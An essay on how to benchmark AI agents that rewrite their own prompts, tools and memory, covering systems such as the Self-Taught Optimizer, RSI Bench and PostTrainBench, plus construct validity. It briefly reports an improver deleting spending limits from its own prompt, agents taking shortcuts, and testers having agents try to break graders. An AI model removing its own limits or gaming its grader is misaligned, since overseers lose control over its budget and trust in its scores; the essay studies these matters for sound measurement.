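# Benchmarks for agents that improve their own tools and instructions

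## The parts of an agent that can be rewritten

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model alone takes in and produces text, but cannot open a file, run a program or carry anything over from one conversation to the next. A surrounding layer of prompts, instruction files, tools, stored notes and control code supplies those abilities. Engineers call this layer the harness (scaffold in older papers). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, when Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing and Trivedy, writing for the agent-software company LangChain, defined it. People were building harnesses before the phrase existed, and they still write most of them by hand.

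Since about 2023, researchers have also let language models write parts of the harness. A model reads the records of earlier runs and edits a prompt or a tool, and the agent tries again with the new version. The model itself doesn't change. A benchmark of this ability has to score the rewriting.

### One bug, followed through the harness

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a booking site whose calendar crashes on 29 February. The harness first assembles the text that the model will receive. This text begins with the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the agent's role, what it may touch and how it should report that it has finished. The instruction file comes next. Many software projects keep one in their main folder under the name AGENTS.md, and here it might give the command that runs the project's tests and put the payment code off limits. The tool definitions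 follow, with a short entry for each action that the model can request. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists the tools that mainstream coding agents offer, which can find, read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web, and start or stop helper agents. The last part is memory, the notes that earlier sessions left behind. A note might record that the tests fail unless the machine's clock is set to UTC.

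The control loop starts when the harness sends all this text to the model. The model replies with a request, such as a search for every file that mentions leap years. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model has found the faulty function and requests a skill, which is a stored procedure for a recurring kind of job (perhaps a page on how to write a failing test before changing date code). The model writes the test, edits the function and runs the test suite. If the conversation has grown too long by then, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is finished, which a stricter harness checks by rerunning the tests, or when the loop reaches its turn limit.

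A set of practitioners' notes, also titled *Harness Engineering*, sorts these parts by timing into guides and sensors. Guides, such as AGENTS.md and skills, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors, such as test runners and linters (programs that check code for likely mistakes), return information afterwards.

Any of these parts can make a run fail even when the model understood the bug. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a rule for distinguishing harness failures from model failures. If the model's reasoning includes the right fix, but the edit tool rejects the patch format, a shell command loses its working directory, the summary drops an earlier constraint, or the loop exits before the tests run, the harness is at fault. If every tool call works, the conversation stays intact and repeated attempts still get the logic wrong, the rule attributes the failure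 to the model's limits and holds that no edit to the harness is worth making. This is a sensible first test, but its second half seems a bit too simple, since editing a skill file can also supply knowledge that the model lacks.

There is no agreed list of parts. Shah and Kathrotia count four components. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, count seven functions, including the scheduling of helper agents and the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which commands run. They place the final scoring, and the records that determine it, outside the harness, so an agent may rewrite its own internal checks but not the grader.

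### Notation, and three sets of tasks

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write the agent after step $t$ as a pair,

$$A_t = (f, H_t),$$

where $f$ is the model and $H_t$ the state of the harness. The model stays fixed. An improver $e$, usually a language model too, takes the old harness and $\mathcal{D}_t$, the evidence from the runs so far, and returns a change:

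$$\Delta H_t = e(H_{t-1}, \mathcal{D}_t), \qquad H_t = \mathrm{Apply}(H_{t-1}, \Delta H_t).$$

In the booking-site example, $\mathcal{D}_t$ would hold transcripts of the calendar repair and many other repairs. The change might be a new line in the system prompt, a rewritten edit tool, or a piece of control code that blocks the exit until the tests pass. If $J(f,H)$ is the agent's score on some set of tasks, the lift after $T$ steps is $J(f,H_T) - J(f,H_0)$, where $H_0$ is the seed harness that the process starts from. This measure is appealing because both terms use the same $f$.

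Wei and colleagues count a change to the text around the model as a change to $H$ only if later runs load the accepted revision and the updating mechanism stays in place for the next round. An agent changes its harness when it works out a reusable procedure and stores it for later runs, but not when it appends to a log or compresses its conversation under a fixed rule.

Testing this is much like giving an open-book exam. Suppose a student may bring one page of notes; the student is $f$ and the page is $H$. While writing the notes, she works through past exams and looks at her marks. Those exams are the search set, the tasks whose results the improver may see while it makes changes. She writes two drafts and sits a mock exam with each to decide which to take. The mock exam is the selection set. The real exam is the test set, which must not influence the writing or the choice. *Elicitation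 or Expansion?* (2026) follows this scheme for harnesses. It selects the optimized harness by its validation score, then runs that harness and the initial one on a common test set.

In the exam analogy, contamination means that an exam question reaches the student or her page of notes before the day. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Her mark alone has poor construct validity as a measure of how well she writes notes, because a student who knows her chemistry does well even with a blank page.

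### Who does the rewriting

In the simplest arrangement, one agent improves another. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Harness, a 2026 system, as working this way, with a stronger outside agent editing the harness of a weaker one. A model can also improve the harness it runs in, so that $f$ does both jobs, as in the Self-Harness method. People usually mean this second arrangement when they speak of self-improvement.

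A system may also rewrite its own improvement procedure, which is the prompts, tools and code it uses to diagnose failures and write edits. In the notation, $e$ becomes part of $H$. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system of self-modifying coding agents. It puts the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into a single editable program, so an edit can change how the system makes all its later edits. In practice, rewriting the improvement procedure is hard to separate from rewriting the rest of the agent, because a coding agent that gives itself a better file editor will also use that editor the next time it works on itself.

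None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some systems change both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA-W* first revises the scaffold, then trains the weights on feedback from the task. Its abstract reports a gain of 16 percentage points over scaffold changes alone on LawBench, a legal benchmark. Changing both may well be the better way to build a strong agent, but it makes harness improvement harder to measure because the gain no longer comes from $H$ alone.

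### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to 2026

The idea of a machine that improves itself goes back to the 1960s, but the first version with a modern language model at its centre is probably the Self-Taught Optimizer. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program $I_0$, the seed improver, that asks a language model $L$ for better versions of a solution $s$ and returns the version that scores best on a utility function $u$. An improver is as good as the solutions it turns out, so they scored it by its average result over a set $D$ of tasks,

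$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big),$$

and then pointed the improver at its own code: $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$. With GPT-4 as the model, average scores on fresh instances of a code-breaking puzzle rose over one to three rounds. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, they fell. One of the better improvers also beat the seed on five tasks that had played no part in its making, by margins that ran from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 on a logic problem. Zelikman and colleagues say plainly that this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also report a small accident that later designers could have learned from. They had first written the spending limits into the seed improver's prompt, and later rounds deleted them, so they moved the limits into the utility function.

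Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, widened the search from one improver program to whole agents. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 writes a new agent in code, tests it, adds it to an archive with its score, and consults the archive before writing the next. For a set of grid puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds. It used the same 20 validation questions to guide the search and to choose among the agents, with 60 other questions kept for testing. The new agents ran on GPT-3.5. In other subjects, the best of them beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points out of 100 on reading comprehension and by 14.4% on a mathematics benchmark. The archive already held those hand-designed agents when the search began. The meta agent itself stayed the same throughout, so it did not get better at designing agents.

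In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) raise that last point as an objection to the earlier work. In their system, the best agent so far edits its own codebase, so a better editing tool also helps with the next edit. They choose the best agent by a weighted sum in which benchmark score counts for half, and low cost and speed for a quarter each. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files. It soon wrote tools to change only the relevant lines, and at the ninth iteration it built one that parses the code to find where a name is defined. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, its score rose from 17% to 53%.

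The 53% score comes from the fourteenth of fifteen iterations in one run, which cost about $7,000; the thirteenth scored 27% and the fifteenth 51%. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score near the middle of the scale by about seven points either way, so much of the variation between iterations may be noise, though hardly the whole rise. Results on the same 50 tasks also helped determine which version would do the next round of editing, so the 53% doesn't show how well the final agent would do on bugs that weren't used for selection. On mathematics and science questions, the gains were marginal. The starting agent averaged 76% on these, while o3-mini, the reasoning model it could call on, scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted reasoning that worked better without them.

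Most systems from 2026 specify which parts of the harness can be edited. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), the improver may edit seven types of component: tool code, middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), the set-up of helper agents, the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) allows edits to four: the prompt, hooks in the workflow, a memory of lessons and the tools. Its memory has a size limit and accepts only rules that could apply to other tasks, which pushes the improver to condense what it has learned. Both systems start with only a short prompt and a single shell tool. *HarnessBank* (2026) splits the harness into an editable part and a locked kernel, which can hold the evaluation and bookkeeping code.

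Some of the reported gains are large. Wei and colleagues relay results from HarnessOpt on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, went from 29.89% to 77.58% with a revised harness and a written skill. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, reached 76.20% with an optimized skill but no changes to the runtime code. Wei and colleagues point out that the two setups were not matched for cost. There is less to gain when the starting harness is already decent. For example, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, with the model unchanged.

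A rewrite can also make an agent less efficient at first. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin that lets a coding agent build its own tools as it works through a series of office spreadsheets. On the first spreadsheet, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rose by 15.7% and the time by 54.9%. The savings began with the second spreadsheet, when the tools already existed, so a test that stopped after one task would have scored the change as a loss.

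### Why the harness might come first

Weng's essay, published in July 2026, is the usual reference for the view that self-improvement will start with the harness. She argues that in the near term a model is unlikely to begin by rewriting its own weights. The harness is a much easier target because it is text and code, and a strong coding agent can search the same space of designs that human engineers search. In her account, this search has already moved from prompts to structured context, then to workflows, then to the harness's code, and lately to the code that does the optimizing. Better harnesses would also let agents do more of the research that produces better models. Wei and colleagues add that an edit to the harness needs no retraining and works on a model that a company offers only as a paid service, and that people can read the edit and compare it with the previous version.

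Weng is more cautious than those who cite her. *Evo-Bench* (2026), one of the new benchmarks, cites her essay for the claim that harness evolution is "generally considered the first step" toward self-improvement. Weng writes that it is hard to predict how much self-improvement will depend on harnesses. She takes the weaker models' losses in the Self-Taught Optimizer as a warning that a recursive set-up achieves little unless its model is good enough. She also thinks that models may eventually absorb many harness improvements, much as hand-made prompt tricks mattered less once models followed instructions better, although agents would still need an interface to outside tools and context.

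## Why existing benchmarks do not test this ability

Developers usually compare agents by their scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and GPQA. In all three, a person chooses the harness before the test begins and keeps it fixed throughout, so an agent that is good at rewriting its own tools has no chance to do so.

### What the agent hands in

In a SWE-bench item, the agent receives the text of a bug report and a copy of the Python project from before the maintainers fixed the bug. It returns a patch, a list of changed lines. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group, which the agent doesn't see, failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so it checks that the bug is gone. The other group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

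A Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction and a container, which is an isolated Linux machine with the necessary files already on it. The task might be to compile an old program or set up a server. When the agent finishes, a test script checks only the machine's final state, perhaps by reading a file or sending the server a request.

GPQA is the simplest of the three. It consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. The agent returns a letter, and the grader compares it with the answer key. The harness is often just a prompt and a few lines of code that extract the letter from the reply.

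If $J(f,H)$ is the score of model $f$ with harness $H$, each of these benchmarks measures $J(f,H_0)$, where $H_0$ is the harness the tester picked. Calculating a lift also requires $J(f,H_T)$, the score with the harness the agent has revised. These tests have no stage in which the agent revises its harness. Leaderboards do contain some information about harnesses, because developers enter the same model with different harnesses and get different scores. But the difference between two such entries mostly reflects the work of the people who built the harnesses.

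The agent also can't carry anything it writes from one item to the next. For example, the agent repairing the booking site might write a short script that lists every date-handling function in a project, which could save time on the next twenty bugs. But SWE-bench starts the next item from a fresh copy of a project, with the original prompt and tools, so the agent spends time writing the script and can't reuse it.

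Existing benchmark questions can test this ability if the agent has to submit a program that answers them instead of answering them itself. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this change to GPQA, SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, and sets of mathematics and programming problems. The agent has up to 12 hours to write the program for GPQA and 24 hours for SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. The grader then runs the program on questions the agent never saw, so questions written to test subjects such as physics now help measure how well the agent builds other agents. *Evo-Bench* similarly reuses five existing benchmarks of web search, office work and general agent tasks.

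### Editing a harness and fixing a repository

A harness is a folder of text and code, so a SWE-bench item could in principle use an agent's harness as the broken repository. The hard part would be writing the tests.

When the agent repairs the calendar, the effect is in one place, and 29 February either crashes the site or doesn't. Compare a new line in the system prompt that tells the agent to write a failing test before it changes any code. This line acts on every later task. Let $p_i(H)$ be the probability that the task agent solves task $i$ with harness $H$. Over $n$ tasks, replacing $H$ with $H'$ has the average effect

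$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i(H') - p_i(H)\big).$$

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. A run either succeeds or fails, and another run of the same model on the same task may have the opposite result.

The terms of the sum can also differ in sign. Suppose the new line raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% on 20 of 100 tasks, lowers it from 90% to 80% on 10 others, where the test suite is slow and the agent runs out of time, and has no effect on the remaining 70. The average gain is $(20 \times 20 - 10 \times 10)/100 = 3$ percentage points. The edit is worth keeping, but an engineer who looked only at the ten slow projects would reject it. With one attempt at each task under each harness, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) can be as large as seven points, so the improvement could easily be measured as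 a loss.

Unit tests are still useful for checking that the edited harness starts and that a new tool returns the right output for a given input. But they can't establish whether the model will call the tool at the right moment, or call it constantly because its description makes it sound useful. An edit can be correct code and still make the agent worse, so the grader has to run the whole agent on many tasks. The result holds only for that model and that mix of tasks.

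The results in *Evo-Bench*, where each improver worked on one harness for all three kinds of task, show how much the mix of tasks matters. The harness that Qwen3.7-Max wrote raised the score by 24.6 points on search and 11.0 on general tasks, but lowered it by 0.6 on office work. Chance could easily produce a fall of 0.6 over 128 office tasks, so it is safer to read this as no gain than as harm. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the harness with the best overall score, which gained 32.8 points on search and only 3.2 on office work.

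### RSI Bench

Benchmarks of AI research seem closer to testing this ability, because the agent's task is to improve something. RSI Bench has the broadest stated scope. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, published it on 2 December 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 researchers. The tasks cover ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures, making inference (running a trained model) more efficient and building better evaluators.

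Each task gives the agent instructions, code, data, models and a working baseline. The agent edits code, trains models and measures results inside a sandbox, where it can run a validation script any number of times. It may use at most 12 H100-hours, which is equivalent to running one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for 12 hours or four for three hours. It then submits its method, instructions for reproducing it and a written summary. The testers copy only this submission into a clean environment and score it on a hidden test.

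The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. If the baseline scores $b$ on the hidden test, the submission $s$ and a perfect solution $m$, then

$$\text{gap closed} = 100 \times \frac{s-b}{m-b}.$$

In Yi and Gosai's example, the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%. The agent gains $74 - 11 = 63$ of a possible $100 - 11 = 89$ points, so it scores $63/89$, or about 71%. An agent that raised a different baseline from 90% to 97% would score almost the same, 70%, after gaining only seven points. A submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, no lower than −100, and an invalid submission gets 0. Each model attempts every task three times, and its main reported score is the average over attempts and tasks.

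Yi and Gosai tested 13 models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored around 25%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. On pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai found that agents made technical mistakes, stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. They hypothesize that recursive self-improvement would require at least proficiency at tasks like these, and conclude that it has not arrived.

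The conclusion is probably right, but 29.7% doesn't mean that agents are 30% of the way to proficiency. A perfect score is a theoretical limit that is impossible to reach on some tasks. For some tasks it is zero loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. Ordinary text is never fully predictable, so a language model can't reach zero loss on it. Cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 might be a very good result, but it would close only 7% of the gap. If the pre-training tasks use this scale, it accounts for part of their low scores. The choice of tasks also lowers the average. Each task accepted from the hundreds of proposals had to pass eight checks. Four frontier agents attempted the task three times each under the real budget, other agents tried to break the grader, and two Scale researchers confirmed that the task was still hard for frontier models. Without a score for human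 researchers on the same tasks, it is difficult to say what score would show proficiency.

The main limitation for studying harnesses is that Yi and Gosai ran each model in one agent harness throughout and drew every task, in their words, "from within the training pipeline". The agent therefore typically improves a dataset, a training recipe or the code that serves a model. It may write itself a script along the way, but the script affects the score only through the submission it helps to produce. Scale Labs seems to treat harness work as a separate subject, since its publication list includes a different benchmark for it, *HarnessOpt-Bench*, dated August 2026.

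RSI Bench is still partly relevant, because an agent that improves a harness also has to guess what is wrong, test the guess, interpret a noisy result and decide how to use the rest of its budget. An agent that stops early on a training task may well stop early when improving a harness too.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is narrower and covers only post-training. The agent receives a small base model, one that has only been pre-trained, and has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on a particular test. It gets no starter code or suggested strategy, but it may search the web, collect data and pick any training method. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests, which range from competition mathematics to health advice.

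In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official assistants trained by the base models' developers. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, puts the best agent at 27.9%. Newer models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which starts at 4.52% and whose official assistant version reaches 44.81%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.48%, Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.77% and Kimi K3 to 30.30%. These scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier averages, which cover all four base models.

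The average combines very uneven scores. The model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 93.5% at calling software functions, compared with 84.0% for the official version. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, it scored 13.6%, compared with 49.2% for the official version. Ten hours seem to be enough to train a small model in a skill with a clear format, but not to make it a good general assistant.

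The harness affects these scores a good deal, but people change it rather than the agent. *TrainExplorer* compares GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, so its ranking is of pairs of model and harness. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* chart lists the harness of each run beside its score. Other researchers have raised scores by redesigning the harness, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of their systems. DataMaster arranges alternative ways of preparing the data in a tree and keeps reusable findings in a shared memory. AutoTrainess divides the work into explicit stages for planning, data, training, evaluation and logging. The higher scores confirm that a better harness helps an agent to train models, but they do not show whether the agent could have devised these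 improvements itself.

Lu and colleagues call their benchmark, in which an agent changes the program around a model, a "dual" of PostTrainBench, in which an agent changes the model's weights. Most other measures of AI research also focus on the weights. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), for instance, defines its subject as everything that goes into training a model, from architecture to data selection, and scores results against published, human and frontier-model references.

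### Auto-Enhance, a proposal from 2024

Auto-Enhance, a benchmark proposed in 2024, started from the gap between improving a model and improving an agent. In MLAgentBench, agents improved machine-learning code, such as a script that trains an image classifier. In Auto-Enhance, an agent would instead improve the research agent that improves the script. The proposal calls the improver the top-level agent and the task agent the reference agent, and the two could be copies of each other. The improver's score would depend on how far the modified task agent outperformed the original on an existing benchmark, such as SWE-bench.

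METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, already had a few tasks of this kind. The reference tasks were simple (one was to count the files in a folder that dealt with machine learning), and METR scored them in coarse steps. Auto-Enhance aimed for harder tasks and a continuous scale. In its one worked example, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt of a much smaller model that had to sort research abstracts into two classes. GPT-4o's two prompts reached 40% and 44% accuracy, compared with 0% and 24% for two naive prompts written by people. GPT-4o needed explicit instructions about which function to edit and which script to run, so the example demonstrates the set-up more than GPT-4o's skill.

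The proposal allowed the top-level agent to change more than the harness. One of its first planned tasks was to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, possibly by retraining it. A score that combined such tasks with prompt editing would have had the same problem as *SIA-W*, which changes the scaffold and weights together.

### Would a coding score do instead?

There is a good argument that testing this ability doesn't require a new benchmark. An agent edits a harness with the same tools it uses on any other repository. If self-modification is just coding, coding scores should predict which agents are good at it, and coding benchmarks already exist and are cheaper to run. Auto-Enhance suggested that SWE-bench might be a good proxy for the ability to improve scaffolds. Auditors have found faulty tests in SWE-bench, but better coding benchmarks could fix that.

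The argument is very likely correct across a wide range of models. A model that can't write working code is unlikely to build good harnesses. The Self-Taught Optimizer improved results with GPT-4 but worsened them with two weaker models. Lu and colleagues found that the few agents that matched human-built harnesses ran mostly on proprietary frontier models. In *Evo-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved lifts of 16.6 and 16.1 points, while the much smaller Gemma-4-31B achieved 6.2.

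But frontier models are better than small ones at nearly everything, so a chemistry test might predict the same ranking. The harder case is choosing between models that code about equally well, where the evidence is thin and somewhat unfavourable to the argument. Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model judging by its name, got a lift of 9.0 points in *Evo-Bench*, slightly less than the 9.7 of the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27b, though the 0.7-point gap is too small to support a conclusion. Lu and colleagues also found that coding agents rarely matched the human-built harnesses. This shows that the task is hard, but coding skill could still determine which models do it best.

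Agents' success at one kind of research work may not carry over to related kinds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 79% of tasks on their own when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. A single success rate for "AI research" would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to delegate the serving code to an agent. However, these figures show that some tasks are harder than others, and a coding benchmark could misjudge how often agents succeed at each task and still rank the models correctly.

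A direct test would take a few dozen models with known coding scores and let each one improve the same seed harness, for the same task agent, on the same budget. The correlation between coding score and lift would then show how much the cheaper test can predict. The number of models matters because lift is such a noisy quantity. Noise weakens a correlation according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_c R_\ell},$$

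where $R_c$ and $R_\ell$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, that is, the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.9, that coding scores have a reliability of 0.95, and that half the variation in measured lift is luck. The expected correlation is then only about 0.62. With nine models, as in *Evo-Bench*, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, which would satisfy both sides of the argument. Repeated runs of each improver would help, particularly since Lu and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same agent.

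A second experiment could test whether improvers struggle more with deciding what to edit or with writing the edit. Half the improvers would receive only the transcripts of failed runs. The other half would also receive a correct diagnosis, for example that the summary step keeps dropping the user's constraints. If coding ability is the main limit, the diagnosis should help little, and the best coders should lead in both groups. If the diagnosis closes most of the gap between strong and weak improvers, the weak ones mainly lack the ability to work out from transcripts what went wrong. SWE-bench tests little of that ability, because each item starts with a written bug report that gives the agent much of the diagnosis.

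## What a score must show to count as self-improvement

An agent that rewrites its harness and gains ten points on a benchmark may have become better at the work. It may also have learned the quirks of the tasks it used to search for changes, spent twice as much computation on each task, or had a lucky set of runs. The score would be the same in each case, so calling the gain self-improvement requires more evidence. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s, and researchers who evaluate AI still use their solution.

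### Construct validity

An employer who has applicants sort blocks can check the test by comparing their scores with their later job performance, without knowing what the sorting measures. A teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should know. Neither method works for a trait like anxiety, because no single behaviour defines it and nobody has a complete list of its signs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a postulated attribute a construct. Construct validation means defending the claim that a test score reflects the construct.

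"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction about sweat, this needs no interpretation. But anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rival explanations. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. So the researcher collects more results and finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly an electric shock disrupts a student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, because a measure of ambition should correlate with career aims.

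The ability to improve a harness is a construct in this sense. If a tester defined it only as the score gain on one benchmark, a buyer could learn nothing from the score about any other harness.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that the different kinds of validity are all evidence for one judgement about what a score means. He also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a harness benchmark would if it let the improver edit only the prompt. Or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, for instance because one improver's task agent had a faster machine and ran out of time less often.

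*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the usual statistical check for construct validity to AI benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). Two harness benchmarks should therefore rank improvers in roughly the same order, and they should still agree after accounting for the models' general strength.

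Benchmark papers often lack this kind of support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it did so and how its designers justified it. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions dealt with contested concepts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

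These percentages are a bit rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also ends in 2024, before the current harness benchmarks existed. Still, the 16% figure is worrying for anyone measuring something as noisy as lift.

### Six claims about one agent

Suppose the makers of a bug-fixing agent called Magpie give it a copy of its own harness, 100 search tasks and ten rounds of editing. In each round, Magpie reads the transcripts of its failures, changes the harness and attempts all 100 tasks again. The seed harness solved 40 tasks, and the best of the ten new versions solves 58.

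The makers' weakest possible claim is that the score rose on the search tasks, and even that requires ruling out luck. A score from 100 single attempts has a standard error of about five points, and the makers picked the highest of ten such scores. If none of Magpie's edits had any effect, the highest score would still average 47% or 48%. For a fairer comparison, the makers run the seed harness and the chosen version five more times on every task. The seed averages 41% and the new version 55%, so the rise is real, but it is 14 points rather than 18.

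A more useful claim is that the score also rises on tasks Magpie hasn't seen. The rival explanation is overfitting, where the edits help with the search tasks and little else. For example, Magpie's instruction file now has a long paragraph about the test runners of the four projects that supplied the search tasks. The paragraph is accurate but doesn't help with a fifth project. On a test set of 200 bugs from other projects, with five attempts at each, the seed harness scores 40% and the new one 49%, a gain of nine points, which is smaller than the gain on the search tasks.

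Next, the makers want to claim that Magpie's edits achieved more than another use of the same computation would have. The new harness makes two attempts at each bug and submits the patch that passes more of the project's own tests. This roughly doubles the computation, and anyone could have set up the seed harness to do the same. With a second attempt and the same rule for choosing, the seed harness reaches 44%, which reduces the new harness's lead to five points.

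The search also used at least 1,000 attempts over the ten rounds. That is five extra attempts for each of the 200 test bugs, and a strict comparison would let the seed harness use them. The search matters less the longer the harness stays in use. If it were run on 10,000 bugs in the coming year, the search would add only a tenth of an attempt per bug.

To claim that Magpie's own changes caused the rise, the makers have to rule out other causes, such as help from people, a stronger model that wrote some of the edits, or an update to the task agent's model between the two measurements. In the third round, Magpie's file-editing tool kept crashing and an engineer repaired it by hand. The makers had measured the seed harness with the broken tool. When they repair the tool there as well and keep the second attempt, the seed harness scores 46%, so two of the five remaining points came from the engineer's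 repair.

That leaves three points, and five attempts per bug are no longer enough to establish them. The difference between two scores from 1,000 attempts each can have a standard error of 2.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points at the usual 5% significance level, the makers would need about 4,400 attempts with each harness, or 22 per bug. If the three points hold up with that many attempts, it is fair to say that Magpie improved itself, because the comparison now measures only the effect of its own edits.

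The makers would also like to say that the gain lasts and does no damage elsewhere. Against this, Magpie may have fitted its harness to passing conditions, or gained on bugs by getting worse at something the benchmark leaves out. Eight weeks later, on a fresh set of bugs, the lead is still three points. But Magpie also reviews code that people have written, and there its success rate has dropped from 71% to 64%. A new instruction to begin every job by writing a failing test makes it write tests when the user only wanted comments. If the company sends it four bugs for every review, the average effect is

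$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 7 = 1.0$$

percentage point. With equal numbers of bugs and reviews, it would be a loss of two points. The claim fails as stated, although a company that mostly has bugs to fix might reasonably keep the new harness.

Finally, the makers might claim that the changed Magpie is better at making further changes. They can't establish this by running a second search and watching the score go up again, because the old Magpie might have found the same edits if it had kept going. They have to compare the old and new Magpie as improvers on the same job. Let $G(H)$ be the average lift that Magpie achieves on some other agent's harness while Magpie itself runs in harness $H$. The claim is then

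$$G(H_{\text{new}}) > G(H_{\text{seed}}),$$

with the same model, target and budget on both sides. The makers choose an agent that fills in spreadsheets and scores 30%. They let each version of Magpie improve it in ten separate searches, always from the same starting point. The old Magpie adds eight points on average and the new one nine, but results from single searches have a standard deviation of about four points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to 5 points. So the makers have no good evidence that Magpie got better at improving harnesses, and they can't exclude a sizeable gain either.

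The six claims require progressively more evidence, but they are not strictly nested. For example, an agent could get better at editing harnesses while its code reviews got worse. Different readers also need different claims. A company deciding whether to install the new harness doesn't need to know who wrote it, but someone forecasting recursive self-improvement does. The forecaster most needs to know whether $G$ went up, and one lift isn't enough to establish that.

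### Do scores predict real work?

An agent could satisfy all six claims on test tasks and still be of little help to people who build agents for a living. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argues for evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

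Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues used this method on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects.

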